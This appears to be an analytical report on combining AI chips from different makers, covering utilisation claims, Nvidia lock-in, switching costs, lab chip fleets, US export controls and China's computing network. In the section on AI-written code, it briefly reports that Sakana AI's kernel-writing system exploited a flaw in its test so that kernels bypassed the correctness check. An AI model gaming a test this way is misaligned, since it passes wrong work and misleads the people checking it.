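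The mislabelling seen at Infinigence also appears in BestHub's *How to Build and Accelerate Multi‑Chip AI Clusters for Large‑Model Training*, an article about Baidu's Baige platform. The article correctly defines MFU as a share of peak speed, but gives an "MFU" of 97% for mixed training on hundreds of chips. Its example multiplies 180 units of combined computing power by 0.97 to get 174.6, which makes sense only if the 97% compares the mixed cluster's performance with the combined performance of the separate clusters.

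### A checklist for the next claim

1. **What is the baseline?** It should be the best output of each group on its own, with settings tuned for that group. The owner's real alternative may be better still. According to CNCF, a foundation for open-source cloud software, China Merchants Bank raised the average utilisation of its mixed fleet from 35% to more than 60% by redesigning the platform that schedules and shares its chips.

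2. **Did the batch grow with the number of chips?** If it did, the claim also needs evidence that the model learns as much from each token.

3. **How large was the model?** Memory becomes a tighter limit as models grow. Yu and colleagues planned runs on two similar Ascend chips with Metis, the earlier planning system. The slowest chip took 1.27 times as long as the fastest for a model with 350 million parameters, and 1.87 times as long for one with 175 billion. A good ratio at 8 billion parameters therefore says little about 100 billion.

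4. **How long did the run last?** A few hundred steps are enough to measure speed. For endurance, a better yardstick is Huawei's claim, reported by Sun (2024), that an Ascend cluster trained a trillion-parameter model for 40 days without interruption, recovering from faults in under ten minutes on average.

5. **Does the figure include failures?** The World Internet Conference reports that the Nanhu Computing Framework, a Chinese system for several makers' chips, spends 98.1% of its time on effective training. That is a share of time and can't be compared with a throughput ratio, but the two multiply. Suppose each of four groups would train for 98% of the time on its own. If their failures are independent and any one of them stops the mixed run, it trains for only 0.98⁴, or 92%, of the time. A ratio of 1.04 from a test without failures then falls to 0.98.

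6. **How much energy does each token take?** Tang and colleagues argue that weaker chips cost less and draw less power, but they publish neither prices nor power figures. Adding the 256 C chips to the 512 others increases the number of chips by half for about 4% more output. If every chip drew the same power, each token would take 44% more energy. Even if a C chip drew half as much as the others, the increase would be 20%.

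7. **How much engineering time did it take?** On a run that would otherwise last 100 days, a gain of 4.3% saves four days and a gain of 12.8% saves eleven. Porting the software to another maker's chip, checking its arithmetic and finding the causes of hangs can easily take longer than that.

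## What mixing changes for firms that depend on one supplier

A firm may accept some lost efficiency if using a second maker's chips gets it a lower price or earlier delivery. Its potential gain depends on how hard it is to leave its current supplier, which outside China is usually Nvidia.

### What ties a buyer to Nvidia

The best-known tie to one supplier is Nvidia's CUDA, which includes a large library of ready-made functions for AI. Koh (2026) explains in *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* that a firm that builds its products on CUDA ties its entire codebase to Nvidia, so switching is a nuisance even if a rival's chip is cheaper or faster. This slightly overstates the problem for a firm that writes its models in PyTorch, because other chipmakers supply their own versions of PyTorch's operators. When such a firm switches, it mainly loses its debugging tools and the kernels its engineers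 have written or tuned for CUDA. These kernels may be a small part of the code, but the chips spend most of their time running them, so a slow replacement slows down everything.

Nvidia also sells networking equipment. In the nine months to October 2025, its data-centre business took in $131.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Computing products accounted for $111.0 billion of that, and cables, switches and other networking equipment for the remaining $20 billion, about 16% of the total. In a rack such as the NVL72, the fast links between the chips are Nvidia's own, so a buyer can't replace some of the GPUs with another maker's. Chips from a second maker need their own racks and spare parts.

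Engineers' skills are harder to measure, but research papers give some idea of which chips engineers learn to use. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts 15,327 citations of Nvidia's A100 and 9,823 of the H100 and H200. Groq's chip, the most cited from a start-up, has 264. The count leaves out most of the work that Google and Amazon engineers do on their own companies' chips.

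The last thing that keeps buyers with Nvidia is the queue for its chips. While chips are scarce, Nvidia decides which customers it supplies first, and a buyer may worry that it will lose its place if it orders elsewhere. Outsiders can't easily check whether that happens, but the worry alone can keep orders at Nvidia. According to an August 2026 article on Huxiu, Nvidia has also secured advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its chips, while would-be rivals admit that they still lack scale.

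A firm that depends on one supplier is also exposed to problems that have little to do with the chips. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, while US authorities were examining whether a Singapore-based company had helped Nvidia chips reach China. Koh reports that experts expect stricter checks on data-centre operators in South-East Asia that buy advanced American chips. A second supplier would protect these operators from the checks only if it were not American, so adding AMD would not help.

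### Why estimates of Nvidia's share differ

Published estimates of Nvidia's share range from about 60% to 90%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI chips, estimates that Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the computing power of all AI chips, and Google and Amazon for much of the rest. Koh cites industry estimates of around 80% of the market for high-end data-centre chips, and Huxiu gives about 90% of the accelerator market.

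Prices can explain most of the gap. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The table shows the cost of one H100-equivalent, calculated from Epoch AI's estimates.

| Chip | Estimated price | H100-equivalents per chip | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 1 | $25,000 |
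| Nvidia GB200 (per GPU) | $33,000 to $42,000 | 2.53 | $13,000 to $16,600 |
| AMD MI300X | $12,500 | 1.32 | $9,500 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | $5,900 |
| Google TPU v6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | $4,400 |

Suppose Nvidia supplies 60 of every 100 H100-equivalents, and other makers supply the remaining 40 at $5,000 each. Nvidia would receive 82% of total sales revenue if it charged $15,000 per H100-equivalent, and 88% if it charged $25,000. A company that supplies 60% of computing power can therefore receive 80% to 90% of the revenue.

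The table's price for a custom chip is what the designer pays its suppliers, as Epoch AI explains in *AI Chip Sales*, so the table doesn't mean that anyone can buy Google's chips for a fraction of Nvidia's price. Google pays Broadcom to turn its design into a finished chip, and a customer who rents TPUs pays Google's profit on top. The figures are also based on peak speed, which chips don't reach in real work. AMD's price is the one an outside buyer could hope to pay, and it is 27% to 43% below the GB200's.

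Huxiu reports that AMD's data-centre revenue more than doubled in a year, to $6.7 billion in the latest quarter. That figure includes ordinary server processors and is still only about 15% of Nvidia's average quarterly data-centre revenue in 2025. About 150 companies are developing more than 200 AI chip designs, many for inference.

It is less clear that Nvidia is losing ground. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reports that customers were starting to switch to AMD's chips even before Huang resigned. But in June, Chen's *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market* (2026) described Nvidia's dominance as spreading from training further into inference, where rivals have the best chance. The rivals' gains may also come slowly, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026).

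### What a buyer saves by switching

Suppose a buyer spends $10 billion a year on Nvidia chips. Another maker's chips cost 30% less for the same rated speed but do 10% less work, and adopting them costs $1 billion, mostly for rewriting and testing software. To get the same work done, the buyer has to purchase 1 / 0.9 times as much rated speed at 0.7 times the price:

$10 billion × 0.7 / 0.9 = $7.78 billion

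Moving everything therefore saves $2.2 billion a year, minus the $1 billion in the first year. The table shows some variations, in billions of dollars.

| Plan | Saved in the first year | Saved in each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Move everything | 1.22 | 2.22 |
| Move half | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| Move everything, but the new chips do 20% less work | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Move everything, but the new chips do 30% less work | −1.00 | 0 |
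| Move half, then use both kinds together in mixed runs with a throughput ratio of 0.9 | −0.88 | 0.12 |

Moving half the work saves little in the first year, because adapting the software costs about as much for half the chips as for all of them. The buyer has to move at least 45% of its spending to break even that year. It may also have to keep engineers for both kinds of chip permanently, a cost the table doesn't include.

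The result depends heavily on how well the new chips' software works. In Meng and colleagues' test of two makers' chips, those with the weaker software did only about 62% as much work per unit of rated speed as the others. At that ratio, a chip priced 30% lower per unit of rated speed costs about 13% more per unit of work than the chip it replaces.

The last row shows why a mixed run is a poor way to save money. The two groups of chips could do the buyer's work separately for $8.89 billion. If working together cuts their output by a tenth, the buyer has to spend $9.88 billion for the same work and loses almost all of the discount. Even before adoption costs, the mixed run saves money only if its throughput ratio is above 0.89. A mixed fleet avoids that loss and keeps the whole discount. The main reason to use a mixed run is therefore a shortage of chips.

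The example also assumes that the whole $10 billion is spent on chips. If $4 billion of it pays for buildings, power and other equipment, the discount applies only to the other $6 billion, but the buyer needs more of everything because the chips are less efficient. The same work then costs (6 × 0.7 + 4) / 0.9, or $9.11 billion. The yearly saving falls to $0.89 billion, and the buyer needs more than a year to recover the cost of adoption.

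### Using the threat to leave

A buyer that can switch suppliers may get a lower price without switching. Huxiu puts Nvidia's profit margin at 75%, so a chip sold for $100 costs about $25 to make. To match the alternative in the example, Nvidia would have to lower its price to $77.80, which would still leave it a 68% margin. The buyer would save $2.2 billion a year. It would probably have to spend much of the $1 billion first, though, because Nvidia has no reason to lower its price for a customer that plainly can't leave.

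Patrick Moorhead, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, says the real risk is to Nvidia's pricing power. He says a customer who can move work among four platforms negotiates from a very different position than one who can't. His comments appear in Ifeng's *Anthropic招股书披露多芯片策略，分析师称或削弱英伟达定价权* (凤凰网, 2026), which relays a Business Insider report.

In a shortage, however, a buyer's threat to switch suppliers is less effective, because Nvidia can sell the same chips to somebody else at full price. A second supplier is then useful mainly because it provides more chips. The threat would be far more effective if there were too many chips. Ken Griffin, who runs the hedge fund Citadel, compares GPUs with airlines, according to Ifeng. GPUs and planes both cost little to run once someone has paid for them, so their owners cut prices steeply rather than leave them idle. With a surplus of chips, a buyer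 whose software runs on any of them could rent whichever was cheapest that month.

### What the large laboratories do now

According to the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic trains its Claude models and serves customers on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPU and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Ifeng reports that Anthropic manages all of these chips as one pool and uses its own software to assign jobs to them according to price, performance and other factors.

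That description fits a mixed fleet, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic has trained one model on several makers' chips at once. Moorhead adds that switching chips remains difficult, especially in training.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Trainium2 chips plausibly made up over half of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, measured by electrical power, and that the rest were Nvidia chips and TPUs. It describes OpenAI's fleet as mostly Nvidia chips. Google's AI laboratory draws on the computing power of its parent company, which holds about a quarter of the world's total for AI. TPUs provide almost four fifths of the parent company's share, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

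OpenAI's fleet will become more varied if its agreements go ahead:

- **AMD** is to supply one gigawatt of MI450 GPUs, with an option to expand to six gigawatts, according to Xpert.Digital. OpenAI's entire fleet used about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.
- **Broadcom** is helping OpenAI to develop its own chip, which Huxiu calls Jalapeno.
- **Cerebras** is to provide 750 megawatts of capacity for very fast responses, as OpenAI announced in January 2026.

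These three agreements are for separate blocks of capacity, which again suggests a mixed fleet, and none of them requires a mixed run. The Cerebras systems could also be used for mixed inference if OpenAI ran the prefill on GPUs, as Cerebras already does in its own cloud.

At the end of 2025, Anthropic used about 1.19 million H100-equivalents and OpenAI 1.74 million, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing that year and OpenAI $16.3 billion. Anthropic thus had 68% of OpenAI's computing power for 42% of the money, but cheaper chips may not explain the difference.

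Epoch AI considers cheaper chips as one explanation. Another is that much of Anthropic's capacity arrived late in the year, so the company had paid for only a few months of it. The two companies may also count their costs differently. The estimate of Anthropic's capacity is uncertain too, since it relies on a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors. The comparison is consistent with a saving but can't show how large it is.

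### New suppliers, new dependence

Anthropic told investors that using several kinds of chip makes it less dependent on any single supplier, but its contracts for those chips commit it to large minimum payments. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), it must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. It pays only as the companies deliver the capacity, but must pay even if the capacity goes unused. Other reports give larger totals, up to $567 billion in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) and $800 billion in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). These totals presumably include less firm spending.

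Such minimum payments weaken a customer's threat to leave. If Nvidia offered Anthropic a very good price next year, the software would let Anthropic move a job off Google's chips, but the move would save no money until Anthropic had used all the computing it must pay Google for anyway.

Some suppliers also finance their customer. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes $42 billion of notes that cover Anthropic's rent for chips. The 9% interest is added to the debt rather than paid in cash, so if Anthropic drew the whole amount, it would owe about $3.8 billion more after the first year. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to Anthropic's revenue.

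A firm that leaves Nvidia can end up with fewer sellers to choose from. Dozens of cloud companies rent out Nvidia GPUs, so a customer can move the same software from one to another. Trainium capacity comes from Amazon, and TPU capacity comes mostly from Google, which also sells AI models that compete with Anthropic's. A firm that uses only TPUs depends on a cloud company instead of a chipmaker. Anthropic avoids this by using both Trainium and TPUs and continuing to buy from Nvidia. Forkast, a trade publication, reports a six-year, $10 billion deal for a site in Norway with Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems.

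According to Martindale (2026), in *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*, Anthropic is also helping to design its own inference chip, reportedly with Samsung as the manufacturer. This could make Anthropic less dependent on Nvidia and the cloud companies, but only if the volume is large enough to cover the design cost, which recurs with each new generation.

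### AI-written code and the cost of leaving CUDA

If AI can rewrite CUDA code for other chips, the $1 billion in the example should fall. AI is well suited to writing kernels because a program can check whether a new kernel gives the right answer and measure how fast it runs. The AI can try many versions without a person reviewing each one.

Meta provides the best evidence from a large company that AI can do much of the tedious work of moving code between chips. Its AI agents correct translated CUDA code until it builds for AMD's chips. Meta has not published what the same work cost without AI, so the savings are unknown.

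Code that builds may still run slowly. Further tuning at Meta made training up to 1.5 times as fast, so an untuned AMD chip may do as little as two thirds of the work of a tuned one, which is enough to cancel a 30% discount. AI can help with tuning too, but somebody has to write a test without loopholes. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI admitted that its system for writing CUDA kernels had exploited a flaw in the test program, which let some kernels bypass the correctness check. Models have improved a great deal since then, and a better test would catch that particular exploit. But a sound test is still needed, particularly because chips from different makers give slightly different results even when they work correctly.

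Anthropic says its flexibility took years and heavy investment to build, which seems to be evidence that firms can't cheaply end their dependence on one supplier. But Anthropic did much of that work before today's coding models existed, and a company selling shares has a reason to describe its advantage as hard to copy.

In the switching example, cheaper programming favours partial moves, and therefore mixed fleets. If AI reduces the cost of adoption from $1 billion to $0.3 billion, a buyer who moves half its work saves $0.81 billion in the first year instead of $0.11 billion. For a buyer who moves everything, the first-year saving rises only from $1.22 billion to $1.92 billion. Cheaper programming also lets smaller firms switch. If their cost of adoption is the same, the yearly spending at which a complete move pays for itself within a year falls from $4.5 billion to $1.35 billion.

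Better code may save the buyer more than cheaper code. If AI tuning raised the new chips' efficiency from 90% to 95% of Nvidia's, the buyer would save another $0.41 billion a year. Within two years, that would exceed the one-time saving of $0.7 billion from cheaper code. But Nvidia's engineers can use the same AI to speed up CUDA code, so the gap between the chips may not close. AI also doesn't change a buyer's place in Nvidia's queue or its contracts with a cloud company.

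On this evidence, AI has probably made it much cheaper to get a model running on another maker's chips. There is weaker evidence that AI can make the model run fast on those chips without engineers who know them well.

### Who gains from mixing

Smaller chipmakers gain because they no longer have to replace Nvidia completely. A new chip has to handle every model and task to be usable in a uniform cluster, but in mixed inference it only has to be good at prefill or decode. Cerebras sells decode to customers whose GPUs do the prefill, while Hygon's chips do the prefill and other chips decode.

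Firms that connect the chips gain as well. Infinigence, the Shanghai company behind the 97.6% figure, raised 2.3 billion yuan (more than $300 million) in 2026. Its business makes sense where there are many kinds of chip and many small customers. A bank or a local computing centre can't afford to tune every model for every chip, but Infinigence can do the work once and sell it to many of them.

Infinigence's position is less secure than the investment suggests. Every new chip generation makes some of its work obsolete, and it needs each chipmaker's cooperation to program the chips well. The largest customers can write their own software, as Anthropic has. Chipmakers also supply connecting software to help sell their hardware, such as Nvidia's Dynamo and Cerebras's KV Portal. If AI makes adapting code much cheaper, Infinigence's costs will fall, but its customers will have less reason to pay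 for the service. Those customers also become dependent on Infinigence, because its software determines which chips they can use.

Forecasts from companies that work on combining different chips call for some caution. In EconoTimes' *Nvidia faces smaller AI chip share as alternatives grow, Akarca says*, the founder of one such start-up, Callosum, predicts that Nvidia's share will shrink as specialised chips gain ground. He also expects demand for computing power to keep growing, so Nvidia could lose share and still sell more chips every year.

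Nvidia also earns money from mixing. It sells Groq 3 LPX as an addition to its own GPUs, and its GPUs can do the prefill for Cerebras. A customer who buys Rubin and LPX racks has a mixed system but still only one supplier. Groq was one of the best-known alternatives to Nvidia until Nvidia licensed its technology, and Nvidia has the profits to make similar deals with other start-ups. Ifeng reports that Brad Gastwirth, an analyst at Circular Technology, told Business Insider that a wider choice of chips doesn't remove Nvidia's advantages in performance, networking and software.

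Nvidia's rivals also need many of the same factories. TSMC makes chips for Nvidia and AMD, and Broadcom orders Google's TPUs from it too, as Epoch AI notes. Three companies make nearly all the world's HBM. One buyer can get more chips by ordering from AMD, if AMD has reserved capacity. If all buyers do this, AMD and Nvidia compete for the same production lines, and total output doesn't rise. Chips made in other factories, such as the chip Anthropic is reportedly planning with Samsung, and chips that use SRAM instead of HBM do add to the total supply, at least until their own factories are full.

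The largest buyers gain the most from mixing chips. Under the terms of the example, a firm that spends $50 million a year on chips could save at most about $11 million, less than the $12 million a year it would cost to employ thirty engineers at $400,000 each. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, also doubts that the effort is worthwhile for smaller companies. Large buyers also tend to pay less for the same hardware. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple, which is not among the biggest buyers of AI chips, paid $51,000 to $55,000 per GPU for Nvidia's GB300 racks, while comparable estimates for smaller cloud companies are about $49,000 for the previous model. The difference is partly due to the newer chip.

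Computing power was becoming more concentrated before mixing different chips became common. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. These companies can afford to design their own chips and adapt their software to chips from several makers, which gives them a cost advantage over smaller cloud companies that depend on Nvidia.

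A small firm can still benefit without adapting any code. If it pays by the token to use a finished model, the model's provider handles the switching between chips. How much of the saving reaches the firm depends on how hard providers compete for its business.

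## What mixing changes for states under export controls

A firm that wants to depend less on Nvidia can pay to switch, but Chinese companies have less choice. The US government decides which American chips they may buy, and the Chinese government decides which of those may enter the country. Both governments keep changing their rules, so Chinese companies now own several generations of Nvidia chips, some slowed down to meet earlier export limits, alongside chips from more than ten domestic makers. Mixing these chips could help China get more computing power from them.

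### The American controls in December 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Its rules rate each chip by total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H200 performs up to 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

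Under a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, officials decide case by case on exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Officials normally refuse exports of chips above these limits, such as Nvidia's B200, which has a TPP of 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second. For chips below the limits, the exporter must show that the sale will not make American customers wait longer for theirs. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of its shipments to American users.

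This last limit applies to each product separately, so a Chinese buyer that can use both the H200 and the MI325X has two allowances. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* combined these two chips with hardly any loss.

Until November, Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad that they could not import. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, had held since 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export. On 19 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed most of this gap. (The rule writes "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier ones wrote "AI".) It makes three main changes:

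- **Overseas data centres** need a licence for advanced American chips if they supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt.
- **Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil** now need a licence for advanced chips whoever the customer is, because BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted from there. American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction.
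- **Chip factories and packaging companies** have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they make for a foreign designer is not a controlled AI chip.

"Large amounts" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). About 760 H200s or 330 B200s reach that limit, so a Chinese customer can run small jobs abroad but not train a large model. Data centres that already supply more have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule is in force, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January and could still change it.

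### Beijing's own restrictions

Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing has let in only a small number of the chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that the US allowed each company to buy up to 100,000 chips and that most had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Beijing wants to reduce dependence on American technology even though Chinese companies are short of computing power.

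The figure of 600,000 needs some caution. At the $25,000 that Epoch AI estimates for an H100, these chips would have cost $15 billion, while Nvidia sold only $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. The stock may have built up over several quarters. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without explaining why that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China.

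The two governments' rules now restrict Chinese companies' use of H200s both at home and abroad. Beijing wants most of the H200s to stay outside the mainland, while the November rule requires a licence for a large overseas data centre that uses such chips to serve a Chinese company.

### The national computing network

China's plans for the chips it already has are much easier to find in official statements. China.com.cn's *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (中国网, 2026) reports that the state planning agency, the NDRC, described a national computing network at a press conference in June. The network has eight national hubs, and a signal takes less than 20 milliseconds to travel between them. The agency's spokeswoman, Li Chao, said that market forces would play the decisive role in building the network and that the technology for monitoring and scheduling its computing power still needed a breakthrough.

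CCTV News's *首个全国产10万卡AI超集群投用 全国算力“一张网”加速成形* (央视新闻, 2026) reports that a trial platform was monitoring more than 60% of China's computing power by August. An official at the NDRC's information centre expects the national computing network to attract 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment by 2030, mostly from businesses. The industry ministry also has a platform, which Economic Daily's *全国一体化算力统筹迈出新步伐* (经济日报, 2026) describes as a marketplace where more than 200 providers offer over 2,000 computing products. The article also reports that the ministry is connecting the platforms of all 31 mainland provinces and regions.

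Such a marketplace is a mixed fleet on a national scale. It can send a job to a centre with free chips, but the job still runs on one type of chip in one place. Some Chinese engineers want to go further. Science and Technology Daily's *我国算力“一张网、一盘棋、一体化”发展格局基本形成* (科技日报, 2026) quotes Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who says that the region around Beijing could split a single job between cities, either by data (data parallelism) or into consecutive stages (pipeline parallelism). In the same article, the general manager of China Telecom calls for joint work on connecting different types of chip.

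Chipmakers are also taking part. In July, Huawei's Ascend business and seven smaller makers, including Moore Threads and Biren, joined an alliance that aims to manage all their chips through common software, according to Yicai's *一体化算力网国产生态联盟迎来新成员* (第一财经, 2026).

### What mixing can add to a country's computing power

The usable computing power of a mixed run is:

*C* = *R* × (*N*₁ × *p*₁ × *u*₁ + *N*₂ × *p*₂ × *u*₂ + …)

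For each type of chip, *N* is the number of chips, *p* the peak speed of one chip, and *u* the share of that speed the chips would reach if they ran the job alone. *R* is the throughput ratio.

Suppose a Chinese company has 10,000 H200s and can borrow two groups of Ascend chips:

| Group | Chips | Peak speed (TFLOPS) | Utilisation | Usable EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 10,000 | 989 | 40% | 4.0 |
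| Ascend 910C | 20,000 | 752 | 30% | 4.5 |
| Ascend 910B | 30,000 | 376 | 30% | 3.4 |

Running separately, the three groups could do a total of 11.9 EFLOPS of useful work. At a throughput ratio of 0.9, a mixed run reaches 10.7 EFLOPS, 2.4 times as much as the best single group. Mixing therefore lets this one company do a much larger training run.

Whether China as a whole gains from combining the chips depends on what they would otherwise be doing. If all three groups were already busy, combining them loses a tenth of their output. If the 910Bs were idle, combining them with the others raises output from 8.5 to 10.7 EFLOPS, or 26%. Mixing can therefore put idle chips to work and combine scattered ones, but it does not raise the 60,000 chips' combined peak of 36 EFLOPS. Even a throughput ratio above 1 only brings them closer to that peak.

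If a fifth of China's total capacity were idle for reasons that mixing could fix, and mixing recovered half of that idle capacity, total output would rise by 12.5%. China's official capacity grew from 2,185 to 2,592 EFLOPS between the end of June and the end of September 2026. At that pace, new chips add 12.5% in about nine weeks. Even if half of all capacity were idle and mixing recovered all of it, output would double, a one-time gain equal to about one year's growth.

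If there really are 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, their combined peak speed is 593 EFLOPS, or 23% of China's capacity in September. Beijing could probably gain more by letting them into the mainland than by mixing every chip it already has.

### How large the gap with the United States is

The 2,592 EFLOPS that the Chinese authorities counted in the whole country are equivalent to about 2.6 million Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI estimates that two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, together used the equivalent of 2.9 million nine months earlier, at the end of 2025. Both companies have been adding computing power since.

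The comparison is rough because the ministry counts speed at 16 bits and Epoch AI at 8 bits, and the Chinese total leaves out any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. But these differences are unlikely to change the overall conclusion, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own most of the world's AI computing power.

Individual chips also differ in performance. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), a July 2025 article for Epoch AI, compared Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, with Nvidia's B200. The B200 was three times as fast and had 2.5 times the memory bandwidth. Blablová and Rahman expected China to stay at least one generation behind. Both countries have newer chips now, and Nvidia's Rubin is about five times as fast as the 910C at 16 bits.

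For the largest training runs, how China's chips are distributed may matter more than their total. Blablová and Rahman calculated that the Ascend chips of 2025 could in theory perform 10²⁸ operations a year. They doubted that this was enough for a leading model, because dozens of developers shared the chips, much of the capacity went to inference, and large Ascend clusters had historically used their chips inefficiently.

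If twenty Chinese organisations split the country's total computing power equally, each would have the equivalent of 131,000 H100s, about a thirteenth of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. To match a run on a quarter of that fleet, more than three of them would have to pool all their chips.

Mixing software can connect chips owned by rivals, but it doesn't give those rivals a reason to pool them. The Chinese state could order them to, although the NDRC's statement that market forces will decide suggests that it does not plan to. A state that wanted one very large training run would therefore have to secure access to the rivals' chips as well as make them work together.

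### What China's largest domestic training runs used

Chinese companies first adopted domestic chips mainly for inference. In 2025, ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training. In June 2026, Shen reported in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that domestic chips had become common in inference, but that no top Chinese model was known to have been pre-trained on them. Pre-training is the first stage of training and takes the most computing power. However, more laboratories were trying to pre-train models on domestic chips.

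The main examples of large-scale pre-training on domestic chips are Meituan's LongCat-2.0, China Telecom's Xing4.1, which used 8,192 Ascend chips, and ByteDance's work. All three companies appear to have used clusters of identical chips. Several of the researchers who built HetAuto, one of the best systems for mixed runs, work at Meituan. If Meituan still trains its large model on identical chips despite that expertise, mixing is probably not worth the extra effort when enough identical chips are available.

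This evidence is limited because Chinese companies announce such runs partly to prove that domestic chips work. A run on one maker's chips proves this more clearly, so mixed runs may get less publicity.

The best counterexample is the Shanghai AI Laboratory's 100-billion-parameter model. Its training run used up to 10,112 accelerators of at least three types, more chips than Xing4.1. Six of its nine clusters had chips rated at about 370 TFLOPS, close to the 376 that Blablová and Rahman list for the Ascend 910B, so Huawei chips may have been used for much of the run. Huawei sells several grades of the 910B, and slower ones explain the lower figures elsewhere. The run shows that a mixture can work at this scale, but the clusters trained separate copies of the model and merged them every two hours, which is much easier than coordinating different chips at every step.

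Even larger domestic clusters have been reported, but with little information about training. The Zhengzhou hub opened a cluster of 100,000 domestic chips in 2026, which CCTV News describes as a shared facility for more than 300 kinds of task, including research on materials and drugs. The Chinese company Zhipu also used 100,000 domestic chips. According to Chen's report on Chinese chipmakers, these ran the finished GLM-5.3-Flash model during a trial in which it processed 62 trillion tokens. That is about an eighth of what all of China used on an average day in June. It is unclear from either report whether all the chips came from one maker.

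### Where the Ascend chips were made

Domestic supply may be less secure than the number of Ascend chips suggests, because foreign factories made important parts of these chips. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, made more than two million processor dies for the Ascend 910B and shipped them to shell companies acting for Huawei, after American controls had banned such sales. Officially, TSMC made the dies for another Chinese company, Sophgo. Engineers who took the chips apart found that the dies matched Huawei's.

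TSMC says it followed all regulations. It stopped supplying Sophgo and reported the matter to the authorities. In mid-2025 it was under investigation in the United States and faced a possible fine of more than $1 billion.

TechInsights, a company that examines chips, reported in October 2025 that it had found TSMC dies and high-bandwidth memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix in samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C. Huawei says it developed the memory for its newer Ascend 950 chips itself, but it may still need another company's factory to make that memory.

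Two million dies, each rated at 376 TFLOPS, could together have supplied 752 EFLOPS, or 29% of China's official capacity in September 2026. The real share must be smaller, since some dies fail during packaging. Huawei can't count on another such delivery, and the November rule makes one harder to get by tightening the checks that chip factories must pass.

If a large share of the existing Ascend chips came from this stock, China has more reason to keep old chips in use, which mixing makes easier. Past growth in the number of Ascends would then also be a poor guide to how many Huawei can make in future.

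### One strong supplier or many

Chinese companies could become independent of American chips by relying on one strong domestic maker, presumably Huawei, or by combining chips from many makers. A single maker is better for large training runs because uniform clusters are easier to build, program and repair. China Telecom has already done a training run on 8,192 identical chips, close to the 10,000 that CAICT, the research institute under the industry ministry, considers necessary to train a large model from scratch.

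Relying on Huawei would replace one dependence with another, though, and leave its customers in the same weak bargaining position that many Western firms have with Nvidia. Huawei's CANN software is also much younger than CUDA, and in 2025 developers complained about crashes and poor documentation. Huawei sent engineers to large customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help them move their code, but smaller customers may not get this help.

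Being able to choose among suppliers gives buyers more bargaining power, but it doesn't give China many more chips. SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, makes most of Huawei's chips, and other domestic designers compete for the same kind of production. In 2025, fewer than half of SMIC's advanced chips reportedly worked, compared with 90% at TSMC. Dividing SMIC's production among more designers doesn't increase the number of working chips.

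Large uniform clusters could still be built if the chips were split between eight designers. Each designer would have 125,000, about twelve times the number CAICT estimates a large run needs. The chips would be too scattered for such a run only if each designer sold them in small lots to many owners.

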